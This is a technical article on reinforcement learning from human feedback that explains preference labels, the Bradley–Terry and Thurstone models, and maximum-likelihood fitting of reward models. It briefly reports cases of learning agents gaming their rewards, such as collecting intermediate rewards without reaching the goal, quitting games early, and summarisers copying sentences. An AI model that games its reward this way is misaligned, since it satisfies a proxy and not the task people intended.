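# Fitting Reward Models to Preference Labels by Maximum Likelihood, and Their Use in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

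## Preference labels, reward models and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula. People compare pairs of the model's outputs and record which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these records so that it assigns a number to any output, tending to score the kind of output people chose more highly. They then train the first model to produce outputs that get high numbers. The method began with simulated robots and video games, became widely known when OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT in 2022, and is now a standard stage in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

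### The parts and their order

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text, the response. After its initial training on a huge body of text, it is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, might continue by asking for the capital of Germany. Developers therefore begin with supervised training, in which people write good responses to a sample of prompts and the model learns to imitate them.

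The later steps use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward. The model being trained is called the policy, π, and it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the supervised starting model, called the reference policy, π_ref, to measure how much the policy has changed from it.

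Next they collect labels by sampling two or more responses to the same prompt and asking an annotator to pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on the responses of many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other is that Cyril Ramaphosa was president at the time of the model's last update, with advice to check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second, and the record of that choice is a preference label. The label doesn't include the reason for the choice, and the annotator may have cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller answer. It also doesn't show that the preferred response is good. As Lambert points out, that response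 only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

The reward model, r_φ, is usually a language model too. Developers copy the supervised model and replace the layer that outputs next-word probabilities with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model's parameters, φ, so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number. This is the first stage of "two-stage" RLHF. In the second, the policy starts as a copy of π_ref and generates responses to new prompts, r_φ scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more probable. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from π_ref. Some accounts describe three steps because they also count the supervised training.

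Developers use a reward model because reinforcement learning requires judgements on more responses than annotators can practically label. In the summarisation experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy produced two million responses during training, while annotators supplied about 60,000 labels. The reward model r_φ judges the rest in the annotators' place, so the policy learns about their wishes in the second stage only through r_φ, and errors in r_φ affect what it learns. Developers can repeat the process by collecting new labels on the improved policy's responses and refitting the reward model.

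### Why annotators compare

The obvious alternative is to write the reward as a program. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a robot that must scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without doing the job. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite real cases, including agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

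Text has the same difficulty. For years researchers judged machine-written summaries by ROUGE, a program that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE scores match human judgments of quality poorly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) optimised one set of summaries for ROUGE and another for a reward model fitted to human comparisons. People judged the second set better.

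The pipeline needs comparisons as well as the demonstrations used in its supervised step. Good demonstrations are expensive, and a system that learns only from them has trouble outperforming the demonstrator. Liu and colleagues observe that for a quality such as tone, there is no single correct response to write down. Comparing responses is also easier than producing them. For example, someone who could not steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still see which of two attempts looks more like one.

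The main reason to ask annotators for comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that people give them more consistently, though comparisons also have a technical advantage in some settings. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and Ziegler and colleagues found that people asked for an absolute number struggled to make fine distinctions reliably. Both groups were reporting experience from their own trials. Christiano and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on how useful each kind of data is when the answers are perfectly consistent. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and fitted one reward model to its comparisons and another to its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the true reward varied so widely that the scores were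 hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

A comparison alone does not record how much better the winner was. Some projects also collect this information. Anthropic's early annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, the developers still used only which response was preferred to fit the reward model. Because reading the prompt takes time, projects often show an annotator several responses at once and ask for a ranking. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

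### Likelihood, the logistic function and KL divergence

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data. Suppose an annotator compares the same two responses four times, picking the first response three times and then the second. A model in which each response wins with probability 0.5 gives that sequence probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063, while a model in which the first response wins with probability 0.75 gives it 0.75³ × 0.25 ≈ 0.105.

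Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make this probability as large as possible. Here the only parameter is the chance that the first response wins, and its maximum-likelihood value is 0.75, the observed share of wins. The same rule applies to a reward model, which may have billions of parameters and is fitted to many thousands of labels on different prompts.

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any real number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. RLHF uses it to convert differences in reward, which can be any size, into probabilities of choosing one response over another. Researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which an annotator's choices depend on an unobserved reward function, the latent reward r*. The probability that the annotator prefers one response to another is σ of the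 first response's latent reward minus the second's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, it is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for a response to π_ref's, averaged over responses drawn from π. If π_ref gives two possible responses probability 0.5 each and π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result. Policy training subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward.

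### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from preferences to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011 under its earlier name, preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, applied it at a larger scale. Their annotators compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per choice. With 700 comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, although each result with human labels came from a single training run.

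On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were more mixed. With human labels, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert. On the driving game Enduro, it outperformed a standard algorithm that had access to the real score, because annotators tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the learner could build on that partial progress. The backflip was the strongest demonstration of the method, because no one had a reward function for it and 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to train it.

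Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, using the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Each label was a choice of the best of four responses, whereas later work mostly used pairs. For continuing a passage in a given style, 5,000 labels were enough for people to prefer the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time. For summarisation, the team used 60,000 labels and got models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which they called "smart copiers". Annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but liked them no better than the first three sentences of the article.

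A year later, Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and much closer supervision of the annotators. They gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement until annotators matched the researchers' own choices 77% of the time. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size with supervised training alone. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries from the largest model trained on feedback about 65% of the time.

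InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, extended the method from a single task to whatever users might ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to label data. They used about 13,000 prompts for the supervised step, 33,000 for the reward model and another 31,000 for policy training. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time for the reward model, while policy training needed no human labels. Annotators preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

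All of these systems are now out of date. In 2026, developers use automatic checks as the reward where a program can verify the answer, as with a sum or a set of software tests, and learned preference rewards where it cannot. According to Lambert, even reasoning models, whose training relies heavily on such checks, still go through a large amount of RLHF. The learned rewards are changing too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single-number reward model with a model that judges responses against written rubrics, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) still trains its policy against a conventional learned reward model.

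### What the pipeline assumes about the annotator

Annotators supply choices between responses, but policy training requires a reward. To derive a reward from the choices, the pipeline first assumes that accuracy, tone, safety and everything else an annotator weighs combine into a single number per response, called a scalar reward, and that the choices follow these numbers apart from some noise.

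It also assumes that annotators share this reward, because developers normally pool everyone's labels and fit one r_φ to them. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness and some from annotators wanting different things, but a model with one reward for everybody has to treat both as noise. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves.

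The last assumption is that people's choices reveal the reward that training should maximise. People can choose consistently and agree with each other, but for reasons that no one would want a model to optimise for. The smart copiers may be an example. Ziegler and colleagues told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, and they suspected that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check that a summary was accurate.

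## The assumed model of how an annotator chooses

With r₁ and r₂ as the latent rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model reads

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

In the fraction, each response has a positive weight, w = e^r, and its chance of being chosen is its share of the total weight. The odds of the first response being chosen are w₁/w₂, or e^(r₁ − r₂). The logarithm of these odds, called the log-odds, is therefore the reward difference, r₁ − r₂.

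| Reward difference | Odds on the first response | Probability that the annotator prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds of being chosen by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability shrinks as the choice becomes more certain. Raising the reward difference from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a point.

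Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it, including one that starts from noise in a person's judgement and another that starts from a rule about ratios of probabilities.

### Noise in the annotator's judgement

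In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how people compare weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting. The same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, so Thurstone concluded that the impression each specimen makes must fluctuate. Economists call models of this kind random-utility models. When this model is applied to RLHF, the annotator forms an impression u₁ = r₁ + ε₁ of the first response and u₂ = r₂ + ε₂ of the second, then picks the response with the larger value. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random noise.

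The choice probabilities depend on how the noise is distributed. Bradley–Terry follows if each ε has a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, for which the probability that ε is at most t is exp(−e^(−t)). The probability that u₁ is at most t is then exp(−w₁e^(−t)), and likewise for u₂. To find how often the first response wins, take every value t that u₁ could have, multiply its probability density by the chance that u₂ falls below t, and add up the results:

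P(u₁ > u₂) = ∫ w₁e^(−t) exp(−w₁e^(−t)) · exp(−w₂e^(−t)) dt

= w₁/(w₁ + w₂) · ∫ (w₁ + w₂)e^(−t) exp(−(w₁ + w₂)e^(−t)) dt.

The last integral is of the density of a Gumbel variable with weight w₁ + w₂ over its whole range, so it equals 1. This leaves w₁/(w₁ + w₂), the Bradley–Terry formula.

Hamilton and colleagues trace an argument for Gumbel noise to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh, who supposed that an impression arises from many small stimuli. The noise tends towards a Gumbel distribution in many cases if the strongest stimulus determines the impression, and towards a normal distribution if the average does. We can't infer from the formula which process is at work in an annotator, since impressions with exponential, Weibull or Fréchet distributions also lead to it.

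Thurstone's model assumes that the two noise terms are independent and normal, each with standard deviation s. Their difference is then normal with standard deviation s√2, so the annotator prefers the first response with probability Φ((r₁ − r₂)/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. The model differs from Bradley–Terry only in its link function.

The two models give similar probabilities when the responses have similar rewards. If we choose s so that both give 0.73 at a reward difference of 1, Thurstone's model gives 0.89 at a difference of 2, and Bradley–Terry gives 0.88. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. The models differ more when one response is much better. At a difference of 5, the annotator picks the worse response about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 1,000 under Thurstone's model.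 The link function can therefore affect the rewards that developers infer when annotators almost always prefer one response.

### Luce's condition and the two buses

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming any hidden impressions. He considered choices from sets of any size and imposed one condition, which was that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. This condition is now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

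Suppose that annotators who see three responses choose A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Under Luce's condition, the 5 to 3 ratio of A to B stays the same when C is removed, so annotators choose A over B with probability 5/8, or 0.625. More generally, if each option's weight is its probability in the full set, then its probability in a smaller set is its weight divided by the total weight of the options in that set. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and the latent reward is the logarithm of the weight. The reward difference between A and B is therefore ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51.

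Independent Gumbel noise leads to the same rule for sets of every size, so it also implies Luce's condition. *Debreu's choice model*, an article in *Theory and Decision*, traces the best-known objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who criticised Luce's model in 1960. A traveller is equally likely to go by car or by blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. Under Luce's condition the car and the blue bus must remain equally likely, and the red bus is as attractive as the blue one, so each option gets a probability of 1/3 and the car's probability falls from 1/2. A real traveller would presumably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

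*Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, uses the example to show what happens when the noise terms are not independent. Whatever makes the traveller favour the bus on a given day applies to both buses, but the derivation gives each bus independent noise.

Rewording a response creates a nearly identical option, so the problem arises easily with text. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. When a large majority of annotators prefer the GPT-4 style, a reward model fitted to pairs correctly scores it higher. But when each annotator chose from one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the fitted reward model scored the GPT-3.5 style higher, even though the majority still preferred the GPT-4 style. This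 happened because of vote-splitting, in which similar answers divide the majority's choices. If 70% of annotators want an informative answer and divide evenly among three of them, each of those answers gets about 23% of the choices, while the single short answer gets 30%.

RLHF mostly uses pairs, where this failure can't occur in the same form. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that Luce's condition places no restriction on a single choice between two options. It does require the odds to multiply across pairs. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, the odds are about 2.7 in each case, so the odds that A beats C must be about 7.4, a probability of 0.88. Equivalently, a cycle of choices, A over B, B over C and C over A, must be exactly as probable as the reverse cycle.

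Testing this rule requires comparisons that form a loop. A dataset with only two responses per prompt has no loops, so the labels on a single prompt cannot contradict the formula, even if it is wrong. The reward model will still score new responses to that prompt, and its predictions about them depend on the untested rule.

Near-duplicates can also break the rule for pairs. Suppose annotators split evenly between two very different answers, A and B. Someone corrects a spelling mistake in A, and annotators prefer the corrected version to the original 99% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, they must then prefer corrected A to B 99% of the time too. In practice, people who preferred B would probably still prefer it, so the figure would stay near 50%. The two versions of A share almost all their noise, which cancels when an annotator compares them, so a trivial improvement decides the choice.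 A model with independent noise can fit the 99% preference only by giving correct spelling a large reward.

### What the formula commits its users to

The model assumes that a response has the same scalar reward whichever response it is compared with. Thurstone recognized that this assumption might fail, because an unusually good handwriting specimen can make the one beside it look worse, though he thought the effect was slight for specimens as complex as handwriting.

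The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which Liu and colleagues describe as a standard assumption. A choice between two excellent answers is as predictable as a choice between two terrible ones if the reward difference is the same. The prompt makes no difference either, so a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 0.73 probability of being chosen, whether the annotator is comparing poems or answers about tax.

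The model also fixes the size of the noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model in which each response's score is random. The derivation requires the difference between two scores to follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. With a scale of 2, a reward difference of 2 would give a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. Setting the scale to 1 is harmless if the scale is the same for every comparison, because it then only sets the unit of reward. But the model assumes the same scale for careful and careless annotators, and for an arithmetic problem with one right answer and an essay that readers could interpret in several ways. Thurstone's general law allowed each specimen its own amount of fluctuation. He made these amounts equal only in his simplest case, which he recommended for "rather coarse scaling".

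The 2026 paper relaxes this assumption by training a reward model that outputs a probability distribution over ratings for each response. The distribution can be wide for an ambiguous response, or have two peaks where annotators disagree. The resulting models were 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. But many of those earlier models used a different underlying language model and different training data, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the treatment of noise.

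The model also assumes that, given the rewards, the noise in each label is independent of the noise in the others. This is doubtful when a tired annotator works through a long batch, or when developers split one ranking of several responses into many pairs.

The formula does not allow for ties, because two continuous noise terms almost never produce exactly equal impressions. Thurstone likewise allowed no "equal" judgements. He assumed that even a minute difference in impressions decides the answer, which he admitted was "probably not absolutely correct". Christiano and colleagues let annotators call two clips equally good, and counted this as half a preference for each clip. Counting ties this way treats indifference as evidence that the clips have equal rewards, since under the model each of two clips with equal rewards is preferred half the time on average. They discarded pairs that the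 annotator could not compare.

### Two readings of the latent reward

Accounts of RLHF often describe r* as if it were a quantity in the annotator's mind that the labels measure. On this reading, the annotator values each response to a definite degree before comparing them, and the noise is error in perceiving or reporting that value. This would require the value to be reasonably stable from day to day and independent of the other response shown. Choices alone could not establish that this reading is correct, because many different processes lead to the same formula.

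Neuroscience gives this reading only partial support. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) note that neurons are well documented to respond somewhat randomly to a stimulus, so noisy valuation is plausible. But they also cite choice experiments that favour "normalization" models, which violate Luce's condition because the brain scales its response to each option by the other options present. The annotator's internal value for each response might therefore be real but change from one comparison to the next.

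The other reading takes r* as a summary of how often people choose one response over another. Thurstone was close to this view, since he called his psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it by the frequencies of people's judgements. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) give a modern version in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution over responses and chooses between any two in proportion to their probabilities. The reward is then the logarithm of that distribution, plus a constant. In a simulation with 32,768 pairs, where this rule generated the choices, a small neural network recovered the distribution closely. Whether real annotators follow the rule is, in their words, "essentially an empirical question".

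Hamilton and colleagues describe a derivation of the Bradley–Terry model that suits the summary reading because it involves no psychology. Each option's expected number of wins under the model must equal its actual number. Many sets of probabilities satisfy this constraint, and the one with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the one that adds the fewest further assumptions, has the Bradley–Terry form.

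The summary reading makes weaker assumptions, but it still requires stable choice frequencies whose odds multiply in the way described above. Otherwise, no single set of rewards will reproduce them. Thurstone assumed that one observer judged each pair often enough to give a proportion. RLHF projects may have only one label for a pair, so the frequency is usually the hypothetical share of annotators who would choose the first response if many of them saw the pair. Thurstone thought it safe to move from one judge to a group provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens. Annotators with different political views or tastes in humour could easily be split in that way.

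How r* is interpreted also affects what a large difference in reward means. If r* is a real quantity, the annotator values the response with the higher reward much more. If r* is only a summary of choices, a difference of 5 means that about 993 choices in 1,000 would favor that response, and people can agree that closely even about something minor, such as a spelling mistake. Policy training uses the size of the difference, so it relies on the first interpretation even when the evidence supports only the second.

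### Allowing for random answers

Annotators also press the wrong button or stop paying attention, even when one option is obviously better. The plain logistic function has no term for these mistakes. Its predicted error rate falls towards zero as the reward difference grows, and at a difference of 10 the annotator should pick the worse option only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers go to each option, so the probability of preferring the first becomes

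0.9 × σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05.

This probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, however large the difference. At a difference of 5, it is 0.944, while the plain formula gives 0.993.

Without the correction, occasional random answers distort the rewards. Suppose that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, and that A's reward is 5 above B's, which is 5 above C's. They choose A over B 94.4% of the time, which the plain formula converts into a difference of only 2.8. The difference between B and C also comes out as 2.8, and adding the two gives a predicted 99.6% chance that A beats C. The actual figure is 95%, because random answers are just as common on this easier pair. No set of plain Bradley–Terry rewards can match all three frequencies, so a maximum-likelihood fit has to compromise. It tends to shrink large differences, because a single mistaken choice on a lopsided pair would otherwise be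 extremely improbable.

The correction depends on an accurate error rate. Christiano and colleagues set the rate at 10% in advance and applied it to every annotator and every pair. If the annotators actually answered at random only 2% of the time, they would agree on up to 99% of the easiest comparisons. The corrected formula cannot give a probability above 95%, so fitting it to higher frequencies would push the reward differences up without limit.

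## Fitting the reward model by maximum likelihood

The Bradley–Terry model gives each preference label a probability that depends on the rewards of the two responses, so developers can search for the reward function that makes the labels most probable. Let x be a prompt, y_w the response the annotator preferred and y_l the other response. A reward model r_φ gives the preference for y_w over y_l the probability σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)). If the labels are independent, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities.

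Developers take the logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum without moving its maximum. They also reverse the sign, because training software minimises by convention. Each label then adds the loss

L(φ) = −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)),

and training minimises the average over the dataset. The loss is about 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 when it is behind by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

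The gradient shows how a single label changes the model. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z), so

∇L = −σ(r_φ(x, y_l) − r_φ(x, y_w)) · [∇r_φ(x, y_w) − ∇r_φ(x, y_l)].

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the reward of the preferred response and lowers the reward of the other. The factor in front of the brackets scales the update, and it equals the probability the model currently gives to the response the annotator rejected. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.12, the factor is 0.88. If it gives that choice 0.99, the factor is 0.01 and the label barely changes the parameters.

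A mistaken label therefore has a large effect on the fit when the model strongly favors the other response. If the model scores one response 5 higher than the other, a label that mistakenly prefers the lower-scored response has a weight of 0.993, while each correct label has a weight of 0.007.

### Three responses and 300 labels

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and annotators compare each pair 100 times. They prefer A to B 73 times, B to C 73 times and A to C 88 times. For simplicity, each response has its own adjustable reward instead of one computed by a neural network.

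The fit starts with all three rewards at 0, so the model predicts that A will win 100 of its 200 comparisons. A actually won 161. Each win adds 0.5 to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to A's reward, and each loss subtracts 0.5, so the gradient is 80.5 − 19.5 = 61, which equals A's actual wins minus its predicted wins. B won 100, as predicted, so the gradient for its reward is 0. C won 39, so the gradient for its reward is −61.

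If each step moves a reward by one hundredth of its push, the first step changes the rewards to 0.61, 0 and −0.61. The model now predicts 142 wins for A, so the next push is 19 and A's reward rises to 0.80. The steps keep shrinking until the predicted wins equal the actual wins, with rewards of 0.995, 0 and −0.995. Only the differences between rewards affect the likelihood, so we can add 0.995 to each to get 1.99, 1.00 and 0, very close to 2, 1 and 0.

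| Comparison | Observed wins out of 100 | Predicted at the start | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73 | 50 | 73.0 |
| B over C | 73 | 50 | 73.0 |
| A over C | 88 | 50 | 88.0 |

The fit is this good because the odds in the example multiply as Bradley–Terry requires. If A had beaten C only 60 times, the best fit would still match A's total of 133 wins, but it would predict 61 wins over B instead of the observed 73, and 72 over C instead of the observed 60.

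Even a perfect fit leaves some loss because annotators do not always make the same choice. With the original figures, the average loss starts at 0.69 and can fall only to 0.51. A model that always predicts the more popular response matches 234 of the 300 labels, or 78%. The accuracy of a real reward model has a similar upper limit when developers measure it against single labels. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72% of new labels from the annotators whose choices they were trained on, about as often as those annotators agreed with one another.

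### When one response always wins

Now suppose that A wins all 200 of its comparisons. The model's predicted number of wins for A can approach 200 but can't reach it at any finite reward, so the gradient for A's reward never falls to zero. The model gives A's 100 wins over B a combined probability of 0.51 if A's reward is 5 higher than B's, and 0.995 if it is 10 higher. Raising A's reward always makes the labels more probable, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The estimated difference between B and C is still finite, at ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99, because each sometimes beats the other.

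Statisticians call data like this separable. In general, a finite fit exists only if there is no way to divide the responses into two groups so that one group wins every comparison between them. (If no comparison pairs a response from one group with a response from the other, the labels don't determine the difference in reward between the groups.) A typical RLHF dataset contains a single label on a single pair of responses for each prompt, and one label never meets this condition.

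The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large rewards. If the penalty is half the square of the reward difference, 100 wins out of 100 give a difference of 3.36, or a predicted 97% chance of winning. One win out of one gives a difference of 0.40, or a 60% chance. Plain maximum likelihood gives an infinite difference in both cases, although 100 unanimous labels are much stronger evidence than one. The regularised estimates depend partly on the penalty, and halving its weight would give larger differences from the same labels.

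*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a single label can badly distort the fit. A response with a true reward of 1 is compared 1,000 times with one rival and once with another, and both rivals have a true reward of 0. The better response wins the single comparison with probability 0.73. In the other 27% of cases, maximum likelihood gives the worse response an infinitely higher reward than the better one, and more labels on the first pair do not correct this.

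### Why the reward model is a network

Separate rewards for each response would be useless in RLHF even without this problem, because the reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models by people's votes. There, 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model on average, which is plenty to estimate 130 separate scores. A reward-modelling dataset with N responses may hold only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

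Statisticians solved a similar problem in the 1970s by computing a competitor's score from its known features, so that results for one competitor also helped estimate the scores of similar ones. Reward models do the same with text. A language model processes the prompt and response in small pieces called tokens, and computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token. Because the model processes tokens from left to right, only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole response. The scalar output head multiplies each number in it by a learned weight and adds the results to give the reward. The network scores the two responses separately, and only the loss compares them.

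Sun and colleagues also prove that this kind of fit can work with sparse comparisons, in the sense that the predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Their result covers a neural network that takes fixed numerical summaries of the text as input. The proof requires the true reward to vary smoothly with those summaries and training to end close to the best possible fit. Developers usually train the whole language model, not just a small network on top of fixed summaries, so the theorem gives some reason to expect the same result in practice but does not guarantee it.

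### One pass over the data

A network with billions of parameters can also memorise its training labels. It then behaves much like the fit with separate rewards, because it can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the rewards in each pair. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to train for a single epoch, or one pass over the training data. The model is then never trained on the same label twice, so it can't lower its loss by recalling labels it has memorised.

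Developers' reports mostly support training for one epoch. NVIDIA trained the 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) for one epoch after finding that longer schedules gave worse results. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch. But *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a test for reward models, cites several projects that got strong results from two or more epochs, and its own team tried one, two and three.

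Zhu and colleagues trace the deterioration to pairs with too few labels, as in their single-comparison example. As a remedy, they move every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction after each epoch, so that a choice recorded as certain becomes, say, a 90% preference. The model learns from pairs with many labels before those labels change much, while a lone label loses its influence. This improved the fit in their simulations and in tests with neural networks. Their account probably explains only part of the problem in large reward models, where memorisation also depends on what the network can recognise in the text.

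Command A's developers used a fixed version of the same idea. They trained on target probabilities, known as soft labels, instead of treating each choice as certain, with targets such as 0.999 for their most reliable pairs and 0.5 for ties. With a target of 0.999, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of ln(999) ≈ 6.9 and rises if the difference grows further. They trained first for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

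### Fitting rankings

When an annotator ranks several responses, developers can write down a likelihood for the whole ranking. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Each choice follows Luce's rule, with weights equal to e raised to the reward. For responses numbered from best to worst, 1 to K,

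P(ranking) = ∏ₖ e^(rₖ) / (e^(rₖ) + e^(rₖ₊₁) + … + e^(r_K)), for k from 1 to K.

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the weights of A, B and C are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 7.39/11.11 × 2.72/3.72 ≈ 0.49. Lambert cites the early open models Starling 7B and 34B as examples whose reward models used this likelihood.

The InstructGPT team instead split each ranking into pairs and applied the ordinary loss to each pair. When they shuffled the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. Pairs from the same ranking share responses, and in a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. The team fixed the overfitting by putting every pair from a ranking into the same training step and averaging their losses. The network then needed to score each response only once, and long rankings did not count for more than short ones.

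Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent judgements, although a ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, three independent comparisons would form a cycle about 13% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking. The loss on split pairs is therefore not the true likelihood of a ranking, even when the Plackett–Luce model is correct.

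Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that both methods still converge on the true reward as the number of rankings grows. The full likelihood has a smaller asymptotic variance, so with many rankings its estimates scatter less around the truth, and simulations agree with this. The same paper shows that a policy that picks the highest-scoring response can still do badly because of poor coverage, a problem that also arises with pairs.

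The proof assumes that annotators follow Plackett–Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Real annotators may not follow Plackett–Luce when choosing from a large set, especially when some responses are nearly identical and split the vote. Breaking rankings into pairs loses some precision but protects against one kind of misspecification, because it relies on a weaker assumption. It gives the right answer as long as the probabilities for each pair follow Bradley–Terry.

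### How much depends on this loss

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward has this property, so the Bradley–Terry loss is one option among several. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier trained to predict whether a single response won or lost its comparison, and developers use its score as the reward. Because the classifier takes one response at a time, they can train it with off-the-shelf software that doesn't handle pairs.

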